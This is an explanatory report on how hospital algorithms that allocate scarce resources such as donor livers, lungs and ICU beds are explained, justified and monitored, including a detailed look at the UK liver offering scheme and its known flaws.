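# Explaining algorithmic decisions that weigh several values: hospital resource allocation

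## What do hospital allocation algorithms decide, and what counts as explaining them?

Hospitals and transplant services use algorithms to help decide who gets scarce resources such as donor organs, intensive care beds, places in extra-care programmes and operating theatre time. "Algorithm" here means any fixed procedure that turns facts about patients into a ranking or a choice, whether it is a points table written by a committee or a model trained on past records. Most of these allocations are multi-value decisions, meaning that they have to serve several goals that can conflict and have no agreed common measure. For instance, treating the sickest patient first may save fewer years of life than treating someone else.

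People disagree about how to judge hospital allocation algorithms. The philosopher Alex John London holds that in medicine verified accuracy matters more than knowing how a system reached its output, and points out that doctors prescribe lithium without understanding why it works. In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) reply that accuracy is not enough when the output decides who gets a scarce resource, because a fair procedure has to be open to inspection. To weigh the two positions, we need to know what the algorithms do and what people mean by explaining them.

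### One liver, several patients

Suppose doctors in the UK confirm the brain-stem death of an adult donor whose liver is fit for transplant, and several people on the national waiting list match it. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ donation in the UK, sets the order in which staff offer the liver. They offer it first to super-urgent patients, such as people whose liver has suddenly failed, then to patients with hepatoblastoma (a childhood liver cancer) and a few other groups in the same tier, and then to people who need a bowel, heart or lung along with the liver. If the liver is suitable for splitting, a child or small adult has priority for the left part.

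The liver reaches the ordinary adult list only after that. The software then randomly selects one of two lists. It has a 90% chance of selecting the list of people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer, and a 10% chance of selecting a smaller list of people with other conditions, known as variant syndromes. On the larger list, it drops everyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg and, within blood-group priorities, ranks the rest by a Transplant Benefit Score, computed from 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. It ranks the variant-syndrome list by waiting time. Benefit scores run to five decimal places, and if two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number gets priority. The transplant centre then has 45 minutes to answer, and the surgeon makes the final decision on whether to accept the liver.

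A patient who gets no offer that night may have been passed over because a child took precedence, the draw went to the other list, she weighs 25 kg less than the donor, or her score was lower. Only the score involves a prediction about her survival.

### What is in use and what is still research

Organ offers are the clearest case of allocation algorithms in routine use. The UK liver scheme has run since 2018 but covers only about half of donor livers, according to the charity British Liver Trust. The other half come from donors whose hearts had stopped, and go to a nearby centre where doctors choose the recipient. NHSBT's *Medical Director Bulletin* reports that a review of the scheme has finished and its changes are moving into implementation.

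In the US, doctors rank liver patients by MELD (model for end-stage liver disease), a score of medical urgency. A transplant programme that thinks the score understates a patient's urgency can ask a national board for an exception, a process that UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* describes. Lungs go by a Composite Allocation Score, which HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* sets out: each candidate gets points for each organ offer, and the highest total has priority. (HRSA, the Health Resources and Services Administration, is the federal agency that oversees the transplant system.)

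Machine learning, in which a computer derives a formula from past records, is still mostly confined to research. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation*, Sharma, Kamal and colleagues (2026) found that most published models had been tested only on past data, usually from a single centre. They note that the US lung score is not itself a machine-learning model, although machine-learning analyses informed the choice of its weights. The most mature exception they describe is InsighTx, which assesses whether a donor lung kept alive by a machine outside the body is good enough to transplant. In a blinded implementation study, it made surgeons more likely to accept suitable lungs and less likely to accept unsuitable ones. It does not address which patient should receive the lung.

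Choudhury, Hoti and Kapoor (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Liver Transplantation*, report that most models for matching liver donors to patients predict survival after the operation, while few estimate how much better off a patient would be with a transplant than without one. A service that wants to allocate livers by that difference also needs to predict how each patient would do without a transplant, which a model of survival after the operation does not do.

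Outside transplantation, hospitals use algorithms less uniformly. In a 2024 national survey, 71% of responding US hospitals said they used predictive AI built into their patient record systems. Of these, 87% used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care and 67% to help with scheduling. A risk flag becomes an allocation decision when a care programme has fewer places than flagged patients.

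The intensive care models that Rueda and colleagues cite classify patients by severity and predict survival. Someone still has to decide whether a bed should go to the patient most likely to die without it or the one most likely to recover with it. *From prediction to practice*, a commentary on the International Liver Transplantation Society's 2025 meeting, describes a related use in managing beds and theatre time, where models forecast demand for intensive care and operating rooms.

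### The three parts of an allocation rule

In this report, an allocation rule is the whole procedure that turns facts about patients and resources into a decision about who gets what. It has three parts. The first makes predictions, such as how long a patient would live with and without a particular liver. The second sets the goal that the predictions serve. The third turns scores into a decision, using tiers, cut-offs, random draws, tie-breaks and human vetoes. In liver allocation, much of what matters morally depends on the second and third parts, though debates about medical AI concentrate on prediction, probably because that is the part that uses machine learning.

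British Liver Trust describes three goals that the NHS considered for the liver scheme:

- Need puts first the person who is worst off without treatment. This keeps deaths on the waiting list low and is easy to understand, and most national schemes work this way. Against it, the sickest may not live as long after the operation.
- Utility puts first the person who will live longest after treatment. It aims to get the most life from each organ, at the price of leaving the sickest to wait, and doctors find survival after transplant hard to predict.
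- Benefit puts first the person who gains most from treatment. The UK scheme follows this goal, which is a compromise between need and utility, and the Trust regards it as the hardest of the three to check.

The UK benefit score starts from two survival curves, each showing a patient's chance of still being alive at every point in the coming years. One curve assumes this particular liver, the other assumes no transplant. The area under a survival curve over a fixed period equals the average number of years a patient would live within that period. NHSBT defines the score as the difference between the two areas:

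benefit = (area under the curve with this liver) − (area under the curve without a transplant)

Three invented patients show how the goals pull apart. The figures are expected years of life within the next five.

| Patient | Without a transplant | With this liver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 1.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Carys | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

An algorithm that prioritizes need selects Ana, one that prioritizes utility selects Carys, and one that prioritizes benefit selects Ben. All three use the same predictions, and more accurate predictions would not determine which goal to adopt.

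The benefit score also leaves out some of what the UK scheme values. It combines need and utility in one unit, years of life. The scheme uses the tiers and the draw to give children priority and to set aside a share of livers for variant syndromes, so nobody has had to convert a child's priority into years of life.

The US lung score, by contrast, assigns points to almost every consideration. These include medical urgency, survival after transplant, whether the candidate once donated an organ, and how far away the donor is. The board of the US transplant network recently changed the weights by emergency action to place lungs more efficiently and cut the distance they travel. Every candidate's score changed as a result, according to HRSA, so a patient could move up or down the list with no change in her lungs.

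### The kinds of algorithm

A points score gives each patient points for a few facts and adds them up. The last step of the US lung score works this way, so anyone with the table and the inputs can redo the sum.

Survival regression is a statistical method that uses data from past patients to estimate how much each fact about a patient raises or lowers the risk of death over time. The resulting formula is used to calculate a survival curve for each new patient. The UK benefit score compares two such curves.

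A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "Is the patient over 60?", whose answers lead to a prediction. A single small tree fits on a page. Sharma and colleagues describe a study of 27,296 lung recipients that combined a tree with regression to sort patients into eight groups by expected survival.

An ensemble of trees combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the common types. An ensemble usually predicts better than a single tree, but it is too large to fit on a page.

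A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations. During training, the computer adjusts the numerical settings of these calculations until the outputs fit the past data. Large networks are the standard example of a model that nobody can follow, but a network can also be small. Choudhury and colleagues describe GEMA-AI, an interpretable network that predicts deaths on the liver waiting list from three blood measurements and an estimate of kidney function.

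An optimiser searches many possible allocations, or settings of a rule, for the one that does best on a stated objective within stated limits. The designers of the US lung score used mathematical optimisation when they worked out its priorities.

A language model is a large neural network trained to continue text. It can take a patient's notes and produce both a recommendation and a fluent reason for it.

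### What counts as an explanation

An explanation has something to be explained and something that explains it. Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, add that a good explanation also depends on who is asking and why. In allocation, people may want to understand the model in general, one patient's score, or the final decision, and an explanation of one can be useless for understanding another. For example, if the random draw went to the other list, even a perfect account of the benefit score would not explain the final decision to a patient.

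An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is simple enough for a person to follow. People cannot follow how a black-box model works, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Researchers have developed post hoc explanations for black boxes, in which a separate method accounts for an output after the model has produced it. Choudhury and colleagues mention the two best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, both of which have known failures. SHAP divides one prediction into contributions from each input, and LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for patients similar to the one in question.

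The quality of an explanation depends partly on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reports what produced the output. The British Liver Trust's explanation of the UK scheme is mildly unfaithful. It tells patients that the algorithm estimates their chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant, and takes the difference. NHSBT's definition instead uses the areas under the survival curves. Suppose two patients would do equally well with the liver, but without it one would die in three months and the other in four years. They would tie under the Trust's description, but the patient with three months left would score far higher under NHSBT's definition. The Trust's simplification for lay readers is probably harmless, but a patient who reasoned from it could misjudge her position.

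A justification, by contrast, shows that the decision was right by the standards that apply to it. Rueda and colleagues argue that this is what patients are due, since clinical decisions affect their health and must not be arbitrary. The last tie-break in the liver policy shows how much the cause of a decision can differ from a justification for it. Anyone can accurately explain that a patient got the liver because of a lower registration number, but studying the software won't establish whether that is a good reason. A hospital can also give an excellent reason for a choice that the algorithm made on some other ground.

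### Explicability and the sources of opacity

Writers on AI ethics often call what they want from such systems explicability. The term goes back to AI4People, an initiative for which the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues drew up a set of principles in 2018. They compared six existing statements of AI principles and found that four principles from medical ethics covered most of their content: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and act justly. They added explicability as a fifth, combining intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

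Accountability and intelligibility do not always occur together. NHSBT is answerable for the liver policy, which names the committees that wrote and approved it, even if most patients could not follow the score. A hospital could also run a model that any statistician can read but nobody answers for. Some bioethicists object that the fifth principle is redundant, because the duties to avoid harm and respect autonomy already oblige doctors to explain themselves. This dispute seems to matter little for allocation, since both sides want the explanation.

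People can fail to understand an allocation rule for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Sometimes they could follow the rule but have not been able to see it, and publishing it solves the problem. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of patient charities asked for the UK liver calculation to be peer reviewed and shared openly. (PSC, primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a disease of the bile ducts.) The policy document lists all 22 inputs, but readers can't tell from a list how much each one counts. For example, the type of donor is an input but currently makes no difference, because the score is used for only one type of donor.

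Publishing a model does little to explain its results if the model is too complex. Rueda and colleagues point out that the designers of a deep neural network can know its whole architecture and still be unable to say why it gave a particular result. In such cases, the choice is between a simpler model and a post hoc explanation.

An algorithm can also be opaque because the reader lacks the training to understand it. A statistician can read a survival regression that means nothing to most of the people whose lives depend on it. Ordish and colleagues draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that transparency requires only disclosure, and that institutions can disclose a great deal without communicating anything to their audience. Translating the rule into plain language helps, as does a tool that lets people try it for themselves. In *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to the draft review,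 the charity PSC Support backed a calculator for working out priority scores and argued that an appeals process could not work without a number that patients can see and understand.

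## Why can't results alone show that a multi-value decision was right?

Outcome-based monitoring means judging an algorithm by measured results, such as survival, without examining how it reached its decisions. If that were enough for allocation, hospitals could use rules that nobody understands, as long as patients did well under them. London gives the best-known defence of this position in medicine.

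### The case for judging by results

London (2019) argued that critics hold black-box models to a standard that medicine does not meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer coming back, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers testing beta-carotene and retinol in people at high risk of lung cancer stopped their trial early because those taking the supplements got more lung cancer and died more often.

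London concludes that where causes are only partly understood, as in much of medicine, careful testing is a better reason to trust a system than an explanation is. A hospital that turns down a more accurate model because a simpler one is easier to understand will miss some diagnoses it could have made. London also wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, and trials that compare it with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients.

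Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reads London and like-minded writers as relying on what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. A criminal trial, the usual example, is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Buijsman also reports that the philosopher Maya Krishnan answers the worry about discrimination by arguing that an auditor who can see how outcomes differ between groups can find bias without understanding the model.

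Buijsman thinks the argument fails even on its own terms, because a person usually stands between the model and the outcome. In one experiment that he cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly stuck to their first answer when the AI disagreed. This is a good reason to measure final decisions rather than the accuracy of the model, but London's defenders can accept it and go on judging by results. (Buijsman also collects arguments that people are owed reasons however good the results are, which is a separate matter.)

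### One organ, three patients and perfect information

The comparison with a trial works less well for allocation. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so the court has a right verdict to aim at, much as a doctor has a right diagnosis to aim at. When a hospital allocates an organ, the right outcome depends on the goal, and people disagree about the goal.

Suppose there is one organ and three patients, and everyone knows for certain how long each will live. A will live 0.5 years without a transplant and 4 years with one. The figures are 3 and 12 years for B, and 8 and 15 for C. As with Ana, Ben and Carys, each goal leads to a different choice. A ranks first on need, C on utility, and B on benefit, because B gains 9 years, compared with 3.5 for A and 7 for C.

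Now suppose the hospital follows all three patients until they die and also knows, as no real hospital could, what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Its results would look like this:

| Who gets the organ | Deaths within a year | Years the recipient lives | Years all three live, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| B | 1 | 12 | 20.5 |
| C | 1 | 15 | 18.5 |

Each choice scores best on the measure that matches its goal. The last column measures the benefit goal again, since the total is highest when the organ goes to whoever gains most from it, so it is not a neutral way to settle the matter. Someone who favours need can argue that an extra year matters more to a person who has six months left. If a year for A counts *w* times as much as a year for B, then A has the stronger claim when 3.5*w* is greater than 9, or *w* is above about 2.6. The hospital cannot learn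 from the three patients' outcomes whether *w* is 1 or 3.

So the hospital can learn from its results whether a rule achieved its goal, but not whether the goal was right. I think this is the main objection to monitoring multi-value decisions by their outcomes. In practice the data are far from perfect, but the objection would hold even if they were perfect.

### Missing outcomes

To check a benefit score, a hospital would need to know how long the same patient would live with the organ and without it, but it sees only one of these outcomes. The problem is easiest to see in intensive care, where doctors often withdraw life support from patients they expect to die. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,431 comatose patients who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest.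 Most earlier research had assumed that such patients would have done badly anyway. Elmer and colleagues asked 38 experts to estimate each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

In 913 cases (63.8%), at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. That is a low threshold, and in 86% of cases all the experts agreed that the chance was below 10%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Most of these patients probably would not have recovered, but nobody can tell from the deaths which of them would have. The experts couldn't settle this either, because in 686 cases they disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%.

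In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to test prediction models on 2,497 patients, including 1,429 whose outcomes nobody could know. They trained one neural network only on patients with known outcomes, and another that also learned from the experts' estimates. They measured each network's AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who recovered above a random patient who did not. For patients with known outcomes, the two scores were almost identical, at 0.882 and 0.884. For the other patients, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and the second's by 5. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have seen almost no difference between the two models, even though their predictions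 differed widely for more than half of its patients.

The second network's probabilities for patients with known outcomes were much less accurate, so it was not better in every respect. Shen and colleagues treat the balance between the two kinds of error as the designer's choice, which has to take into account how each would harm patients.

Hospitals learn how treatment turns out only for the patients they select, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out what she would have done if released. The paper also cites research on lending algorithms, in which tests on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Likewise, if a transplant service has always ranked people with a certain heart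 condition too low to get an organ, it has no results to show whether they would have done well.

Statistical methods can partly make up for the missing outcomes of people who weren't selected, but they depend on assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how well the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy can be estimated from data with these gaps. If the people who made the earlier decisions knew things that the data leave out, the answer may be only a range. To get a single answer, the analyst has to assume that selection was unrelated to outcomes among people who look alike in the data, and that every kind of person had some chance of selection. The first assumption fails if surgeons act on signs of frailty that the data don't record, and the second fails if a strict cut-off rules out everyone below a certain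 score. Changes in organ supply help a little, because a score that is too low one week may be high enough the next.

Results also arrive late, and the date of the check can determine which choice looks best. In the three-patient example, giving the organ to A looks best after one year, because all three patients are alive. After five years B looks best, with two patients alive instead of one. After thirteen years C looks best, because everyone has died under either of the other choices. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes that a trial of a prediction model can also take several years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed so much that researchers need to adjust the model and test it again.

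Average results can improve even when some patients do much worse. If a new rule gives 90 patients an extra year each and shortens the lives of 10 others by five years each, average survival rises by 0.4 years. The second network in Shen and colleagues' study had a similar flaw. It came closer to the experts on average partly by giving nearly all the patients with unknown outcomes a very low chance of recovery, including those whom every expert had given more than 1%. A hospital can check for such losses by comparing results across groups, but only if it has recorded which relevant groups its patients belong to.

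### Self-fulfilling predictions

A prediction can also change the results that people later use to check it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom the treatment helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted.

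In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 70% for slow-growing tumours but falls to 30% for fast-growing ones. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. Anyone tracking the AUC would think the model had improved, even though the policy had caused 20 more deaths within six months for every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours.

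A rise in AUC can also mean that a model helped patients. The same researchers analysed a simple setting in which a hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now uses a model to treat only the group with the better outlook. If the hospital used to treat everyone, a higher AUC means that the model did harm, as in the radiotherapy case. If it used to treat no one, a higher AUC means that the model did good, because the treated group now does even better. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of survival do survive. The researchers also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, using it made no difference to outcomes. Either the hospital treated the same patients as before, or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect.

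Retraining can make the problem worse. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so she does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such refusals, the hospital retrains the model on its own records, and the prediction for patients like her falls to 0%. Conversely, if a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to drop and doctors prevent it, the useful warning looks like a mistake.

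*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That leaves less data to learn from, and may leave none about a kind of patient the hospital has always refused. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can hinder learning even when it does not change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, they still don't find out whether the prediction was right.

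Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best remedy is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly give the model to some care teams and not others, then compare how their patients do. They criticize guidance from US and European regulators for focusing on whether predictions stay accurate. London also asked for trials, so self-fulfilling predictions are a stronger objection to routine monitoring than to his full proposal. But a trial that compared a need rule with a benefit rule would still produce results like those in the table above, with each rule doing better on some measures.

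### Cost as a proxy for need

Monitoring can also fail by tracking the wrong result. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra-care programmes. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year and used that cost as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for need. At the hospital they studied, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

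The algorithm predicted cost accurately. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with health records, they found that Black patients at the threshold for automatic entry had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were. The researchers simulated a fairer rule by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. Under this rule, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

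Doctors, who made the final decisions, corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each score band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The researchers found the disparity by comparing results, so the study partly supports outcome-based monitoring. But they had to look at health as well as cost, and they could trace the cause only because they knew what the algorithm was predicting. They then trained new models to predict total cost, avoidable cost or chronic conditions. The share of Black patients in the top 3% ranged from 14.1% with total cost to 26.7% with chronic conditions, although the researchers thought a hospital could defend any of the three as a measure of who would benefit.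 In the three-patient example, A has the greatest need but gains least, so health systems may be wrong to assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain most from these programmes.

### Fairness measures that conflict

A hospital that monitors fairness has to choose a measure of it, and the choice matters. Suppose a score estimates each patient's risk of getting worse without extra care. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied three conditions that one might want such a score to meet for two groups of patients:

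- The score is calibrated in each group, so that 80% of the patients with a score of 80% get worse, whichever group they belong to.
- Patients who will get worse have the same average score in both groups.
- Patients who will not get worse have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the same share of each group will get worse. The reasoning is short. Let *r* be the share of a group that will get worse, *y* the average score of those who will, and *x* the average score of those who won't. Calibration means that the average score in the group equals *r*:

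*r* × *y* + (1 − *r*) × *x* = *r*

This rearranges to (1 − *r*) × *x* = *r* × (1 − *y*). The second and third conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups. Given those values, only one value of *r* fits the equation unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1), so *r* must otherwise be the same for both groups.

For example, take two groups of 100 patients and a score that puts each patient's risk of getting worse at either 80% or 20%, and is calibrated in both groups. In the first group, 50 patients have the high score and 50 will get worse, including 40 with the high score. In the second, 20 have the high score and 32 will get worse, including 16 with the high score. A programme that takes everyone with a high score reaches 80% of the patients who need it in the first group and 50% in the second. One auditor could call the score fair because it means the same thing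 for everyone, another could call it unfair because it misses a larger share of the patients who need the programme in the second group, and both would be right about the results. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one condition over another, and they note that the theorem applies equally to scores that people assign by judgement.

Two decisions can also have the same result for different reasons. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who are identical except that they belong to different protected groups, such as racial groups. Both get the loan, so comparing outcomes shows nothing wrong. But the model counted debt more heavily against one applicant and gave the other more credit for income. Similarly, two patients might both be refused an intensive care bed, one because treatment was unlikely to help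 her and the other because the model counted her postcode against her.

This is a problem for Krishnan's claim that auditors can find bias from outcomes alone. She could reply that a bad reason will eventually produce a bad result by changing the decision for a later patient. That is probably true if the hospital treats enough patients and records the right facts about them. But somebody has to suffer the bad result first, whereas a person who could read the rule might have spotted the postcode in it before the hospital used the rule.

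### Monitoring many measures at once

A defender of outcome-based monitoring can argue that all this calls for more monitoring. A hospital could track deaths on the waiting list, survival after treatment, total years of life and several measures of fairness, and break each down by group. This would catch more problems. For example, tracking health alongside cost would have caught the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

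The hospital would still have to decide what to do when the measures disagree. In the three-patient example, suppose it adds up the years that everyone lives and gives a bonus for avoiding a death in the first year. If the bonus is worth 5 years, B should get the organ. If it is worth 6, A should. If the hospital drops the bonus and instead counts the recipient's own years of survival twice, C should. The choice changes only because the weights do, since the results of giving the organ to each patient stay the same.

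Readers can easily overlook the weights behind a result when a study reports a single winner. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) simulated 500 patients competing for 50 scanning slots and 30 monitored beds. With equally accurate predictions, choosing patients by how much they would gain scored 18–25% higher than choosing those above a risk threshold. This is evidence that accuracy alone does not determine how well an allocation rule performs. But the score multiplied each patient's reduction in risk by a severity weight and subtracted a penalty for severely ill patients who missed out. Ferzana set the weights and the penalty, and different values could change the gap. Ferzana also warns that maximizing the total may conflict with fairness between groups.

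A hospital could avoid adding the measures together by setting a limit for each, such as a maximum number of deaths on the waiting list, but it would then need to justify the limits. It could also ask the public what the weights should be. This seems reasonable, but a survey is evidence of what people value, not of how patients fared.

### Where results are enough

Outcome checks work well when people agree on the goal and can see the result for everyone soon afterwards. For example, staff can check a forecast of tomorrow's demand for intensive care beds against the number the hospital actually needs that day. Many diagnostic tools can also be checked this way. If specialists can establish whether a patient has an eye disease, researchers can test a model against their findings. London's argument is strongest here.

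Results can show which of two allocation rules better serves a goal they share. If two benefit scores are both designed to add as many years of life as possible, a well-designed trial could show which one adds more, and a hospital could act on the result without understanding either score.

Results can also show that a choice was bad without showing which choice was best. Suppose there is a fourth patient, D, who will live 6 years without the organ and 8 with it. Compared with giving the organ to B, giving it to D leads to the same number of deaths in the first year, a shorter life for the recipient and fewer years in total. Need, utility and benefit all count against D. A hospital that chose D would need another reason, such as a long wait or an earlier promise, and would have to state it.

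## What did monitoring reveal and miss in UK liver allocation?

NHSBT has tracked the results of its liver scheme since it began in March 2018, and outside researchers have tested the formula that ranks patients. Monitoring showed that deaths on the waiting list fell and that some groups got few offers, but people had to examine the formula to find out why.

### How NHSBT built the score

Before 2018, livers went to the transplant centre for the donor's region, where doctors generally chose the patient in greatest need. In 2013 NHSBT set up a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival after joining it. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how statisticians used past records to simulate three rules, which ranked patients by need, utility or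 benefit. NHSBT chose benefit after comparing deaths and years of life under each rule. *Survival Benefit-Based Deceased-Donor Liver Allocation* (Schaubel, Guidinger and colleagues, 2009) had already evaluated a similar system for the US.

The Transplant Benefit Score compares predicted survival with and without a transplant, and NHSBT built a statistical model for each prediction. A methods paper, NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), sets them out. Both are Cox regressions, a common kind of survival regression. A Cox regression starts from the risk that a reference patient faces at each moment, and multiplies it by a number, called a hazard ratio, for each way in which the actual patient differs:

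patient's risk = reference risk × ratio for age × ratio for kidney function × …

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the original model for patients without cancer, for example, someone with twice as much creatinine had about 75% more risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant while waiting than an otherwise identical patient.

NHSBT fitted the original waiting-list model to data on 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012. Its inputs were age, sex, type of liver disease, four blood tests, kidney support, whether the patient was in hospital, and the year of joining the list. The post-transplant model used data on 3,484 transplants from the same years. It predicted how long a patient would live with a working new liver, and its inputs also included facts about the donor, such as age and cause of death. Both models had separate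 versions for patients with liver cancer, which also used facts about their tumours.

The data behind the waiting-list model are missing some outcomes. Doctors used to transplant the sickest patients first, so those patients left the waiting-list data just when they were most likely to die. If the statisticians had treated them like any other patient who left the list alive, waiting would have looked safer than it was. They corrected for this by giving more weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, which made the estimates less precise. Few people wait more than two years, so there was also little data on survival without a transplant in years three to five. For a 2022 update, NHSBT estimated the reference curve with help from other registries.

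### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues found that in the first two years, fewer patients died on the waiting list than before, and survival after transplant was no worse. Patients also lived longer from the day they joined the list.

Later figures are less clear. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) follows adults who joined the ordinary list. The first two rows below predate the scheme. "Died" includes patients who left the list because their condition got worse.

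| Year of joining the list | Transplanted within a year | Still waiting after a year | Died within a year | Died within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 19% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 19% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 25% | 9% | 12% |

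Deaths within a year are still slightly lower than before the scheme, but most of the reduction in deaths within two years has disappeared. More patients than before are still waiting after a year. The pandemic probably explains the 2020/21 figures, because NHSBT suspended the score for over three months and four centres closed temporarily. It is less likely to explain the figures for patients who joined the waiting list in 2022. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

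It is hard to know how much of the early gain came from the score, because the scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, suspect that the national list helped patients with urgent needs in regions that had been short of livers. Surgeons' decisions matter too. Excluding the first wave of the pandemic, NHSBT offered 4,419 livers through the scored list, but patients named on that list received only about 2,400 of them, and one patient had 34 offers.

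According to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page, the scheme aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The 90-month review assesses progress on the second aim much better than on the first, because it reports survival only for the first year after transplant.

### Why cancer patients got few offers

Monitoring revealed one serious problem. By November 2019, the committee overseeing the scheme had raised concerns that patients with liver cancer were getting few offers, and NHSBT agreed to set up a group to consider updating the score. The group ran 14 simulations, and new estimates came into use in October 2022, almost three years later.

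Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, showed what had gone wrong with the original formula by scoring invented patients with chronic liver disease, first without cancer and then with it. Adding a small tumour roughly doubled predicted survival without a transplant, which made an offer less likely. In the scheme's first three years, excluding the pandemic suspension, patients with cancer were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to die or become too ill for a transplant while waiting.

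Based on the tables in the methods paper, one possible cause is the joining year that NHSBT assumed for newer patients. The original models gave each year of joining the list its own hazard ratio, but the data ended in 2012. NHSBT had to treat everyone who joined later as if they had joined in one of the earlier years, and it chose the first year in each set of data, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with it. In the models, 2006 was the most dangerous year for patients without cancer, while the risk for cancer patients was 2.6 times as high in 2011 as in 2009. The choice may therefore have made waiting look too dangerous for patients without cancer and too safe for patients with it. The yearly figures for cancer are rough because they come from only 660 patients, but NHSBT itself found that the reference curves moved a great deal depending on the year it chose.

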